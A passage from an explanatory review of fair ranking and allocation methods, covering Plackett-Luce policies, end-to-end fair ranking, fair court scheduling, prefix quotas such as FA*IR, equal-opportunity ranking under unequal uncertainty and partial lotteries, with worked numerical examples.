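| K, L, M | 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.333 |
| K, M, L | 3/6 × 1/3 | 0.167 |
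| L, K, M | 2/6 × 3/4 | 0.250 |
| L, M, K | 2/6 × 1/4 | 0.083 |
| M, K, L | 1/6 × 3/5 | 0.100 |
| M, L, K | 1/6 × 2/5 | 0.067 |

With one case a day, the average waits are 1.65 days for K, 1.93 for L and 2.42 for M. Doubling all the scores would change the weights to 9, 4 and 1 and raise the probability of the order K, L, M to 0.51. The differences between scores determine who tends to go first, and scaling all the scores up makes the policy less random.

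### How the lottery learns

The training objective subtracts a penalty for unfairness from the usefulness of the policy π, averaged over all the lists in the training data:

$$\max_\pi\ \text{usefulness}(\pi) - \lambda\,D(\pi).$$

D measures the disparity in exposure, and the developer chooses the weight λ. Neither term can be calculated exactly for a long list, because there are too many orders. Singh and Joachims therefore draw a few orders from the lottery, 10 or 25 at a time in their experiments, and estimate the direction of improvement from those. For usefulness, which they write as Δ, the estimate rests on

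$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta(r)-\bar\Delta)\,\nabla\log P(r)\bigr],$$

where the bar marks the average and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. An order that does better than average becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely.

Suppose the lottery draws L, K, M, and L turns out to be the only positive. The agency reaches L on day 1, which is 0.93 days earlier than the average of 1.93. The gradient of log P for this order is +0.67 for L's score, −0.25 for K's and −0.42 for M's. K's score falls less than M's because K was drawn before M. Training multiplies these figures by 0.93 and by a small step size, then passes the changes back to the model's parameters. The same estimate works for the penalty, because exposure is also an average over orders.

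### A disparity measure that looks one way

When one group has very little merit, the 2018 linear program may be unable to make exposure proportional to merit. Singh and Joachims get round this by measuring disparity in one direction only. If X is a group's average exposure and U its average merit, and group A has at least as much merit as group B, then

$$D = \max\left(0,\ \frac{X_A}{U_A}-\frac{X_B}{U_B}\right).$$

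The penalty applies when the group with more merit gets more than its proportional share. A version for individuals averages the same quantity over pairs of cases.

Among the six job applicants, the men have slightly more merit on average. D is 0.54 when all the men are ranked first but zero when all the women are, although the second order is just as lopsided. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019), a reviewer objected that the measure's direction should depend on which group has historically lost out, not on which has more merit. NeurIPS accepted the paper but agreed that it hadn't motivated the measure well enough.

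The measure is easier to defend as a training penalty than the reviewer allowed. Putting all the women first would incur no penalty, but it would lower usefulness from 3.819 to 3.777. A policy with proportional exposure also incurs no penalty and keeps usefulness at 3.804, so training would prefer it. The measure would be useless for auditing because it can't detect unfairness to the group with more merit.

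### Web search, simulated lists and credit

Singh and Joachims first tested their method without any fairness penalty, on web search data from Yahoo with 19,944 training queries. They measured the top ten results by NDCG, which divides the usefulness of a list by that of the best possible list, so 1 is perfect. A linear model scored 0.761, slightly above an older linear method at 0.759. A small neural network reached 0.771, but gradient-boosted trees, which their method can't train, reached 0.790. When they added the penalty for unfairness to individuals, disparity on both training and test queries fell towards zero as λ rose.

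One of their experiments used simulated data: 100 lists of ten candidates, with about eight from a majority group and two from a minority. Each candidate had two features between 0 and 3, and relevance was their sum, capped at 5. For minority candidates, the researchers set the second feature to zero but left the true relevance unchanged. A model that relies on both features therefore underrates the minority. With a small λ, the trained model weighted both features about equally. With a larger λ, it relied mostly on the first feature, and its orders became more random.

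Singh and Joachims compared end-to-end training with a two-stage method that fitted a linear regression and then applied the 2018 linear program. As they raised the fairness weight, the two-stage method became less fair, because it gave exposure in proportion to estimated merit and the estimates were biased against the minority. End-to-end training did better because it measured disparity against true relevance, which revealed that the second feature was misleading.

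The comparison may be flawed. The linear program's fairness constraint appears in the paper's appendix with the inequality reversed, so that it limits the exposure of the group with *less* estimated merit. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used the constraint in that form, it would help explain the poor result.

The lesson also depends on the minority's labels being right. A model trained end to end on Chicago's citations could correct for a bad feature but not for a lenient inspector. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) extends the approach to biased and noisy feedback, but correcting for the bias requires knowing where it comes from.

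For the credit test, Singh and Joachims drew lists of ten from a German dataset of 1,000 people, with four people who weren't creditworthy for each one who was. The groups were men and women. Over five runs, a higher λ reliably reduced disparity but made the rankings somewhat less useful, while the two older methods failed to trade usefulness for lower disparity. The paper shows these results only as graphs. The reviewers wanted more modern comparison methods and called the simulated data too much of a toy example, which seems reasonable.

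### Solving the exposure program during training

The weight λ has no natural unit, so a health department that wants no group to wait more than two days longer than average can't set that limit with λ. It has to train many models and see which one comes close. Averaging the penalty over lists can also obscure unfairness. If group A waits longer in one list and group B in the next, signed differences can cancel, leaving a penalty of zero. The one-sided measure can't cancel because it is never negative, but its average can still be low when a few lists are very unfair.

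Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, put the exposure linear program inside training instead. A neural network scores the cases, and the program finds the most useful lottery whose exposure gap stays within a set limit. The training loss is the regret, the true usefulness lost because the program had estimated scores instead of true ones:

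$$\text{regret} = \text{usefulness of } P^*(u) - \text{usefulness of } P^*(\hat u).$$

Here u denotes the true scores, û the estimates, and P* the program's answer. The regret compares both policies by their true usefulness. It has no usable gradient because the program's answer changes in jumps. The researchers replace it with a smoother upper bound. They get the bound's gradient by solving the program twice, once with u and once with 2û − u, which doubles the model's errors. The difference between the two answers shows which errors affect the order.

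Kotary and colleagues tested their method on lists of 20 from the German credit data and from Microsoft's web search data, and every list met the chosen limit. The two penalty methods they compared it with exceeded the limit on some lists and produced less useful rankings. But the linear program is what guarantees the limit, so a two-stage method that applies the same program to finished scores has the same guarantee. The advantage end-to-end training can offer is more useful rankings. Kotary and colleagues suspect that the tasks were rather easy, since their results came close to the theoretical maximum, and they call for harder benchmarks.

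The main drawback is computing time, because the program must run for every list at every step. For the 1,637 restaurants in Chicago's pilot, its table would hold about 2.7 million probabilities. With one column for each of about 40 working days, it would hold about 65,000, which is more manageable but still a lot to solve thousands of times.

### Three defendants and three court dates

In the queues discussed so far, everyone prefers an early place. Court dates are different, because a slot that suits one defendant may be impossible for another. Someone who works nights or relies on a bus may miss an 8:00 hearing, and a missed hearing can lead to arrest or detention. Most US defendants do appear, but courts give defendants' scheduling preferences the lowest priority, according to Dinh, Kotary and colleagues (2024) in *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules*.

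They define a defendant's utility as the chance of attending the assigned slot. Suppose a court has three slots and three defendants, P, Q and R, with these chances:

| | 9:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The court could maximise the sum of the three utilities, which is the expected number of people who appear. It could also maximise the smallest utility. Dinh and colleagues use an ordered weighted average, which ranks the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. For three people, the weights they use are in the proportions 3, 2 and 1:

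$$\text{OWA} = \tfrac12\,u_{\text{lowest}} + \tfrac13\,u_{\text{middle}} + \tfrac16\,u_{\text{highest}}.$$

Each rule picks a different one of the six possible schedules.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Sum | Lowest | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 9:00 (0.90) | 11:00 (0.90) | 14:00 (0.30) | 2.10 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| Largest OWA | 9:00 (0.90) | 14:00 (0.65) | 11:00 (0.50) | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0.617 |
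| Largest minimum | 11:00 (0.55) | 14:00 (0.65) | 9:00 (0.55) | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.567 |

Maximizing the sum leaves R with a 30% chance of appearing. Maximizing the ordered weighted average raises that to 50% and lowers expected appearances by only 0.05. Maximizing the minimum raises R's chance by another five points, but P's chance drops from 90% to 55%. It can also waste utility, because it doesn't distinguish between schedules that are equally good for the worst-off person.

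An ordered weighted average with decreasing weights always rises when someone gains and nobody loses, or when a little utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. These properties hold whether the weights fall steeply or gently, so a court has to decide how much R's chances matter compared with everyone else's. Equal weights give the sum of the utilities, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives the minimum. For fairness between groups, Dinh and colleagues average the utilities in each group and then apply the same formula to those averages.

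### From a defendant's details to a date

The network learns from past groups of defendants, called pools, for which the researchers know every defendant's utility for every slot. Each training step has four parts:

1. The network predicts the utilities from details such as work hours, transport and childcare.
2. A matching program assigns defendants to slots so that the sum of the *predicted* utilities is as large as possible.
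3. The researchers calculate the ordered weighted average of that schedule from the *true* utilities.
4. They adjust the network to raise this average. To see how, they run the matching program again with slightly altered predictions and compare the schedules.

The matching program maximises a sum because that is fast. Finding the schedule with the largest ordered weighted average is much harder, and the time needed grows quickly with the number of groups. Matching took 0.002 seconds for a pool of 12 defendants, each counted as a separate group.

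A sum-maximising program can still produce a fair schedule if the network's predictions are wrong in a suitable way. With the true chances for P, Q and R, the program would send R to 14:00. If the network learned to predict R's chance there as 0.20 instead of 0.30, that schedule's predicted sum would fall to 2.00. The program would then choose the schedule with the largest ordered weighted average, so training rewards the network for this error.

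### Results against two-stage training

Each pool had 12 defendants and 12 slots, and Dinh and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 new pools. They report regret as the percentage by which a schedule's ordered weighted average falls below the best possible value.

| Fairness between | Regret with 25 training pools | Regret with 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 9.2% | under 10% |
| Employed and unemployed defendants | 13.8% | under 10% |
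| Groups with different work hours | 12.1% | 11% |
| Users of public and private transport | 14.3% | 12.5% |

With 4,000 pools, two-stage training had about 6 percentage points more regret than end-to-end training for employment and 4 more for transport. The difference was smaller for work hours and smallest between individuals. Dinh and colleagues also trained a network end to end on the plain sum, and for employment its regret was 0.9 points higher than under two-stage training. So end-to-end training helped only when the network was trained on the fair objective.

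Two-stage training still did worse with 4,000 pools, which is a little surprising because a neural network should learn such simple data well from that many. The reason may be that the two-stage method predicted one average value for each defendant and slot, then planned as though that value were certain. Wang and Chen note that this doesn't hurt the result when the objective is linear in the predictions. An ordered weighted average isn't linear, because its weights depend on who turns out to be worst off. A two-stage method that planned for a range of possible preferences might close some of the gap, but Dinh and colleagues didn't test one.

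### Invented defendants

These results come entirely from synthetic data. Dinh and colleagues found no dataset that links court times to preferences along with details such as race and childcare, so they generated one from census data and interviews with scheduling experts. Some of its assumptions are odd. For example, 80% of White defendants in the data depend on public transport, compared with 60% of other defendants, although they argue that such barriers fall mostly on poor and minority defendants.

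A bigger problem is that the utilities make more sense as shares of preference than as chances of attending. Each defendant's values for the 12 slots add up to 1. If these were chances of attending, someone equally able to come at any of three times could have at most a one-in-three chance of appearing at each, and defendants would miss most hearings. The experiment therefore shows that the method can satisfy stated preferences more evenly, but gives no estimate of how many missed hearings it would prevent.

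Training a network for a field test would require each defendant's chance of attending every slot, but a court learns only whether the defendant came to the assigned slot. The court could assign some slots at random to learn how attendance depends on the time, or it could ask defendants when they can come. Asking is difficult because many defendants lack reliable phones or email. But if a court can reach them, it may not need a network to predict when they can come, so any trial should compare the network with asking defendants.

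The trial would also have to randomise whole sessions, since giving one defendant a slot takes it from another. If 15% of defendants now miss their dates and better scheduling could cut that to 13%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take nearly 5,000 defendants under each method. It would take more once the court allows for similarities between defendants in the same session. The trial would need to record missed hearings and arrests for missing them, overall and for the groups the schedule is meant to protect.

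### Faster and steadier training

Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024) make end-to-end training more practical in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*. They apply the court study's ordered weighted average to the exposure of groups in search results. They add this average to the objective instead of setting a hard limit on the exposure gap, so the program can be solved by repeated sorting. On long lists, this was more than ten times as fast as the method of Kotary and colleagues. It also worked with three to seven groups, where the older program usually had no solution. However, the agency loses the guarantee that each list's exposure gap stays within a chosen limit.

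Other methods keep the exposure gap in the training loss. *Learning to Rank with Top-$K$ Fairness* (2025) adds the squared difference between the groups' average exposures, with a weight the developer must choose. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) lets the developer set a maximum gap, 0.015 in its ranking experiment, and adjusts the weight during training to meet it. The limit used during training is stricter than the developer's maximum, to allow for noise in small batches of data. Letting the developer set the maximum answers another complaint from the NeurIPS reviewers, who said developers should be able to choose the permitted disparity directly.

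Plackett-Luce lotteries are harder to train than early results suggested. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* tested PL-Rank, a fast way to calculate their gradients, and found that performance collapsed within 250 passes through the data. An earlier study had stopped after 40. Harrie Oosterhuis, who invented PL-Rank, co-wrote the paper. The paper's new method calculates the exact chance that each case comes next, while older methods relied on the cases the lottery happened to draw. With 100 sampled orders per update on Microsoft's data, it reached an NDCG of 0.482, compared with 0.456 for PL-Rank and 0.479 for the best simple alternative. On fairness objectives, it did no better than the simple alternative.

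Just before publication, the researchers found that their gradient mistakenly left out the chance that a document gets no place in the top ten. They published a correction but hadn't yet repeated the experiments. In a queue with limited capacity, the missing term would concern the cases the agency never reaches.

### What an agency gives up

When an agency trains in two stages, an auditor can check whether the probabilities are right and, separately, whether the order is fair. End-to-end training merges these questions. R's score of 0.20 would fail a calibration check, but it produces the fairer schedule. A clerk couldn't tell R what the number means, and a defence lawyer couldn't tell whether it reflects bad data or a deliberate adjustment. Wang and Chen include prediction error in the training objective alongside fairness and regret, which should keep the scores closer to real estimates.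 An agency could also train a separate, calibrated model for staff to read.

Plackett-Luce training requires data on people's groups to measure disparity, but the finished model can rank new cases without that information. The linear program requires everyone's group each time it runs. Plackett-Luce therefore has a legal advantage for a US agency, which could hardly defend a list reordered by race.

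The lottery is a drawback when a queue is drawn only once. With two identical cases from each of groups A and B, a Plackett-Luce policy gives every order the same probability, so it puts both cases from one group first a third of the time. An agency using the linear program can choose A, B, B, A every time. The simulated experiment also suggests that some of the fairness came from making the order more random, which weakens the reason for using a model.

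Many agencies may not have enough data for end-to-end training, because each training example is a whole queue with the outcome of every case in it. Search engines have thousands of these a day, but Singh and colleagues could get only 16 complete 60-day periods from four years of Chicago inspections. An agency can create more queues by drawing cases at random from its records, as in the German credit test, but these miss conditions that affect many cases in a real queue at once, such as a heatwave that spoils food across the city. The method in the court study worked well with 25 pools, but on data far simpler than a real court's.

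A change in budget is also a problem, because training fixes the value of each place in the queue. Suppose an agency trains a model when it can handle only one of three cases, K, L and M, and K should come first. Training then doesn't reward the model for putting L and M in the right order. If the agency later has room for two cases, it needs that order and has to train again. With calibrated probabilities, it would only have to take the next case on the list. An agency whose capacity changes every year would probably do better to improve its predictions and recalculate the order, unless it can show on its own past queues that end-to-end training finds more positives or shares the waiting more evenly.

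## Unequal uncertainty: constraints on every prefix of the list

Better predictions need better data, and agencies rarely have equally good data on every group. A clinic has little data on patients who seldom see a doctor, and a lender has almost none on people who have never borrowed. A calibrated model gives such people scores close to their group's average. Those scores are correct on average, but when capacity is small, they leave nearly the whole group too low in the queue to be served.

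### Thin files and middling scores

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, 5,000 in each of groups A and B, and can visit only 100 of them, or 1%. Each group has 500 positive cases. The only useful entry in the files is a warning flag. One case in ten should have the flag, and 55% of those cases are positive, compared with 5% of the rest. Group A's files are accurate. In group B, because of a clerical error, half of the files have the entry from another group B case, and nobody knows which half.

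A flag in group B has an even chance of belonging to the case. If it does, the case is positive with probability 0.55. If it doesn't, the flag is uninformative and the probability is the group average of 0.10. A flagged case therefore scores 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.325, and an unflagged one scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075.

| | Score with a flag (500 cases) | Score without (4,500 cases) | Positives |
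|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Group B | 0.325 | 0.075 | 500 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated, and the two groups have the same base rate and the same number of positives. But every flagged case in A outranks every case in B, so all 100 visits go to A, where they find 55 positives.

A calibrated score is the average outcome of cases that look alike on file. When files contain less information, each average covers a wider mix of cases and comes closer to the base rate. This also keeps group B away from the bottom of the list, so the same scores can favour either group, depending on the budget. If the agency could visit 5,000 cases, it would visit B's unflagged cases before A's and reach 92.5% of B's positives but only 55% of A's.

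One group can get most of the places even when the files are better than these. In the simulation by Bachmat and Livni Navon, twice the variance was enough to give one group more than 80% of the places.

### Minimum numbers at every prefix

One remedy is a quota that applies to every prefix, so that an agency can't meet it by adding the missing group at the end. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, designed such a quota for lists of people, such as candidates on a job site. Someone names a protected group and a target share p. The method then tests whether the list could plausibly have come from coin tosses that pick a protected candidate with probability p at each place. If x of the first k candidates are protected, the list passes at k when

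$$F(x;k,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j} > \alpha.$$

F is the chance that k tosses would produce x protected candidates or fewer, and α is usually 0.1. With a target of 50% and nobody protected in the first four places, F is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the list fails. At least one protected candidate must appear by place 4. The same calculation gives a minimum for every prefix:

| Length of prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
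|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Target 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Target 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

To build a list, the algorithm sorts each group by score, then repeatedly takes the higher-scoring of the two groups' top remaining candidates, unless the table requires a protected candidate next. On the job site XING, the first ten results for "copywriter" in January 2017 included one woman, in seventh place, although women made up 27% of the first forty. With a target of 40%, that list fails at place 5 because it has no women by then.

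Each prefix tested gives a fair list another chance to fail. A list of twelve generated by fair coin tosses would break at least one of the minimums for a 50% target about 15% of the time, rather than the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore make each test more lenient by lowering α. For a list of 100 with the same target, lowering α from 0.1 to about 0.021 keeps the overall failure rate at 10%.

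This makes the quota weak on short lists. In the twenty-case example, the ten high cases in score order are A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B, B, A. If group B is protected with a target of 50%, the minimums in the table move one B case from fifth place to fourth, which raises group A's average wait from 2.2 to 2.4 days and lowers group B's from 3.8 to 3.6. Correcting for ten tests reduces the minimums to one B case by place 5, two by place 8 and three by place 10, and the original order then passes. Allowing for chance makes sense for an outsider who suspects discrimination, but an agency that draws up its own order has no reason to leave a group as far behind as chance might have put it.

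The minimums also don't depend on merit. Scores decide the order within each group, but the target comes from outside, usually from a law or a voluntary commitment. Spain, for example, requires that women make up at least 40% of candidates in its larger voting districts. A later survey by Zehlike and colleagues explains that the method assumes differences in scores between groups result from different circumstances. This is defensible when the scores are suspect. But if a group has 70% of the positives, a target of 50% can leave many of them waiting, and the test would not detect the problem.

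### Equal shares of each group's positives

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) replaces the outside target with the expected number of positives in each group, which is the sum of the model's scores for that group. A calibrated model can estimate that number well even when it can't identify which cases are positive. In the 10,000-case example, the scores add up to 500 in both group A and group B.

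Write S for the share of a group's expected positives that the first k cases contain:

$$S_G(k)=\frac{\text{sum of scores of G's cases among the first } k}{\text{sum of scores of all G's cases}}.$$

Equal-opportunity ranking keeps the gap

$$\delta(k)=S_A(k)-S_B(k)$$

as close to zero as possible at every k. Rastogi and Joachims justify this by comparison with a lottery. If an agency drew cases from a hat, then after any number of draws it would have reached the same expected share of each group's positives. They take that property as their definition of fairness between groups, and look for an order that keeps it but finds positives much faster.

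The algorithm sorts each group by score. At each step it compares the top remaining case from each group and adds whichever one leaves the smaller gap. It never changes the order within a group, and it takes little more computation than sorting.

For the ten high cases, the method first compares A's first case (0.85) with B's (0.80). Each group has 4.0 expected positives, so starting with A would put the groups' shares 21 percentage points apart, while starting with B puts them 20 apart, and the method chooses B. Adding A's first case then shrinks the gap to about one point, and the groups alternate from there. With two visits a day, the agency handles one case from each group every day, and the detection times are 2.9 days for A and 3.0 for B. This schedule is also the more likely of the two in the exposure program's lottery, but here it is chosen without a lottery. The shares are never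 more than five points apart at the end of a day, so the result stays fair if the money runs out early.

The criterion diverges from demographic parity when groups differ in size. Rastogi and Joachims give the example of choosing whom to assess for eligibility for a medical trial. Group A has 17 people with full diagnostic records, and group B has 8 people without insurance or test results. The expected number of eligible people under the model is four in each group.

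| Order | First four scores | Expected eligible from A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by score | A 0.9, A 0.9, A 0.8, A 0.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Demographic parity | A 0.9, B 0.6, A 0.9, A 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity | B 0.6, A 0.9, B 0.6, A 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Demographic parity gives B about one place in three because B is the smaller group, although it has half of the eligible people.

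### What the guarantee covers

Let N be a group's expected number of positives and p its highest score. Rastogi and Joachims prove that for two groups the gap never exceeds

$$\delta_{\max}=\frac12\left(\frac{p_A}{N_A}+\frac{p_B}{N_B}\right).$$

That is 21 points for the ten high cases but less than a tenth of a point for the 10,000, so the gap matters only in short queues. A further bound concerns usefulness. If a and b are the scores of the last cases taken from each group, the share of all positives still missing after k cases exceeds the smallest possible share by at most

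$$\frac{2}{N_A+N_B}\left|\frac{a-b}{a/N_A+b/N_B}\right|\,|\delta(k)|.$$

For the first four people in the medical trial, this comes to 3 points. "Smallest possible" here means smallest among orders that are at least as fair at that point. The bound shows that the simple algorithm does almost as well as an exhaustive search, but it doesn't limit how much an agency gives up by adopting the criterion.

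In the paper's other example, a college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. Of the 10,000 majority applicants, 1,000 have a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the rest have a 0.01 chance. All 2,000 minority applicants score 0.1 because the model has little information about them. In score order, staff fill the class after reading about 556 applications, all from the majority. With equal shares, they would have to read about 1,300, including 840 from minority applicants, and the class would include about 84 minority students. Staff would read more than twice as many applications, but every student admitted would still be qualified because staff decide only after reading. A health department with a fixed number of inspectors can't add inspections in this way, so it would miss more hazards.

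In simulations, Rastogi and Joachims ranked 61 candidates from two groups, each with about 15 expected positives. They varied how much more uncertain the model's predictions were for one group than for the other. In the table, unfairness is the size of the gap summed over all 61 prefixes, and usefulness is the improvement over random orders.

| Order | Unfairness, very unequal uncertainty | Unfairness, nearly equal | Usefulness, very unequal | Usefulness, nearly equal |
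|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 | 14.58 |
| Sorted by score | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 | 14.62 |
| FA\*IR | 13.33 | 2.95 | 11.98 | 14.62 |
| Demographic parity | 11.09 | 2.42 | 10.07 | 14.49 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 | 14.62 |
| One random order | 5.96 | 6.49 | 0 | 0 |

FA\*IR was almost as unfair as plain sorting. Equal-opportunity ranking lost about 14% of the usefulness when uncertainty was very unequal and almost none when uncertainty was nearly equal. A single random order was several times as unfair as the equal-opportunity order, because random ordering is fair only on average.

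They also trained a model to predict high incomes from US census records and checked the resulting rankings against people's real incomes. The gap stayed near zero for Black and white people in Alabama, and for four racial groups in New York. In an audit of Amazon searches, the researchers found larger gaps than necessary between Amazon's own brands and others, but they had to estimate relevance with their own model, so they don't treat this as proof of favouritism.

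The method assumes that scores are calibrated within each group and that a reviewer who looks at a case sees the truth. Chicago's inspectors do not meet the second condition. Under-recording cancels out only if it is by a constant factor, as with equal detection time. *Ensuring Fairness in Priority-Based Admissions with Uncertain Scores*, a workshop abstract on scarce resources, warns that well-meant interventions can backfire when they rely on estimated scores, and proposes adjusting the scores first.

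Rastogi and Joachims say their rule avoids disparate treatment because it treats both groups symmetrically and doesn't name either as disadvantaged. But the rule uses group membership to place cases, so the legal limits on ranking by race still apply.

### The price when capacity is scarce

In the 10,000-case example, equal shares require 37 visits to group A and 63 to group B, which find 41 positives instead of 55. Group B gets more than half of the visits because each one is less likely to succeed. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that when base rates are equal and one group has more high scores, equal opportunity gives the other group at least an equal share of the places. It is then stricter than demographic parity, though people usually think of it as milder.

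The loss can be almost total. Suppose the leading cases score s in group A and t in group B, with s larger, and the groups have equally many positives. The best order finds s positives per visit, and equal opportunity finds 2st/(s + t). The price of fairness, as a ratio, is

$$\frac{s}{2st/(s+t)}=\frac{s+t}{2t},$$

which grows without limit as t approaches zero. To see this in numbers, change the example so that only 1% of each group is positive. In group A, 100 cases score 0.45 and the rest score almost nothing. In group B, the files are useless and everyone scores 0.01.

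| Rule | Visits to A and B | Positives found |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | 100 and 0 | 45 |
| Equal opportunity | 2 and 98 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 and 50 | 23 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 and 50 | 23 |

Few agencies would accept a fall from 45 to 2 for the sake of equality between groups. Bachmat and Livni Navon offer two weaker rules. Proportional fairness maximises

$$\sum_G w_G \log u_G,$$

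where w is a group's share of the population and u is the expected number of positives found per member. For two groups of equal size, this amounts to maximising the product of the positives found in each. It resembles the product rule of Saito and Joachims, applied to groups instead of individuals. A group with nothing would make the product zero, so neither group can be left out, but the total counts as well. With two groups of equal size and calibrated scores, this rule always finds at least half as many positives as the best order.

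Achievable equal opportunity compares the positives found in each group with the number the agency would find if it spent its whole capacity on that group, which here is 45 in A and 1 in B. The agency must find the same fraction of that number in every group, so positives it could never have identified don't count. With m groups, an agency following this rule finds at least 1/m as many positives as it would with the best order, and some examples come arbitrarily close to that limit.

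Losing half of the positives is still a serious drawback, and in this example the 50 visits to group B are expected to find only half a positive in total. The weaker rules also abandon much of what made equal opportunity attractive, because a positive in A has a 45% chance of a visit, compared with 1% for a positive in B. When the files are useless, no rule can find many of B's positives, and the agency can only choose how many visits to devote to looking for them.

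A simulation with less extreme scores gave smaller differences. Among 10,000 people with about 23 positives and capacity for 1%, the best order found 1.6 positives, equal opportunity 1.1 and proportional fairness 1.3. (The paper says per 1,000 people, but its own averages imply 10,000.)

Goethals and colleagues studied how the price changes with capacity. Their main argument is simple. Making an allocation fair means swapping some chosen cases for others, and an agency can't swap more cases than it chooses. The drop in the share of positives found therefore can't exceed capacity divided by the base rate, so it must be small when capacity is very small. This seems to contradict Bachmat and Livni Navon, but the two papers measure different things, as the original 10,000 cases show:

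| Visits | Found by score order | Found under equal opportunity | Fall in positives found | Fall as a share of all 1,000 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 41 | 26% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 438 | 352 | 20% | 8.6 points |
| 5,000 | 738 | 700 | 5% | 3.8 points |

With 100 visits, the agency loses only 14 successful visits, but that is about a quarter of its successes. An agency that reports its success rate would see it fall from 55% to 41% and might well consider that a large loss.

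On four of the six datasets that Goethals and colleagues tested, the loss in successful decisions was likewise largest when capacity was small. On the other two it peaked at medium or high capacity. Averaged over all capacities, equal opportunity lowered precision (the share of chosen cases that are positive) by at most 1.4 percentage points, and demographic parity lowered it by up to 6.9. Which constraint lowers precision more depends on the data, however. When the researchers added noise to the disadvantaged group's records only, both losses grew, and the loss from equal opportunity grew faster. Published estimates of these losses are therefore a poor guide for an agency with a different budget or sparser records.

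### Drawing lots

Some philosophers would use a lottery to handle uncertainty. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* derives two conditions from John Broome's theory of claims: everyone with a claim must have some chance of receiving the resource, and that chance must be higher for people with stronger claims. Drawing cases with probability proportional to their scores satisfies both. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery might give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger rather than to a patient who would die without it.

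The paper proposes a partial lottery. For example, the highest scores get half of the places, and a weighted lottery among the cases nearest the cut-off decides the rest. The researchers tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, using a hypothetical support programme with places for a quarter of them. The programme was meant to reach those who would still be out of work after a year. Drawing lots for half of the places lowered the success rate of about 63% by only 0.8%.

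Another version uses disagreement between models. The researchers trained eleven models on random halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all eleven put in the top quarter. They drew lots for the remaining places, weighted by how many models had chosen each person. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size around the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%.

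These are small losses for giving more people a chance, but neither lottery would help group B in the original 10,000-case example. The cut-off falls among A's 500 tied cases, so a lottery near the cut-off includes nobody from B. Retraining wouldn't help either, because every model trained on enough of these files would score B's flagged cases at about 0.325. Partial lotteries protect people whose scores might easily have come out differently, whereas group B's scores are stable but rest on too little information. A weighted lottery over all 10,000 cases would give each group about 50 visits but find only about 24 positives, compared with 41 for the equal-opportunity order.

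Lotteries can also bring back the arbitrary cut-offs they are supposed to remove. Many research funders now accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots with equal chances for those in between. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance by more than 0.3. They suggest letting the chance rise in a straight line with the score u:

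$$P_i=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ w\,u_i+b\}\}.$$

The funder chooses the slope w, and b is the value that makes the chances of selection add up to the number of places. With a slope of 2, the chances for cases scored 0.849 and 0.851 differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) instead estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal and uses overlaps between the ranges to decide where to randomise. That could bring group B into the draw if the ranges account for the information missing from its files.

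*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey in which participants strongly disliked randomisation as a way to settle disagreements between equally good models. The paper suggests that machine learning may give people the impression that a best answer exists and that drawing lots is too crude. Even supporters of lotteries accept limits on their use. Courts, for example, shouldn't draw lots for verdicts, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how strong the case is against somebody else.

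### Checking the files first

A more practical reply is that the agency should find out more before it sorts or draws lots. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender with $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400 to provide. Five applicants have good credit histories, and lending to each is worth $750. The other eight have no credit history, and lending to each is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or nothing, which averages $500.

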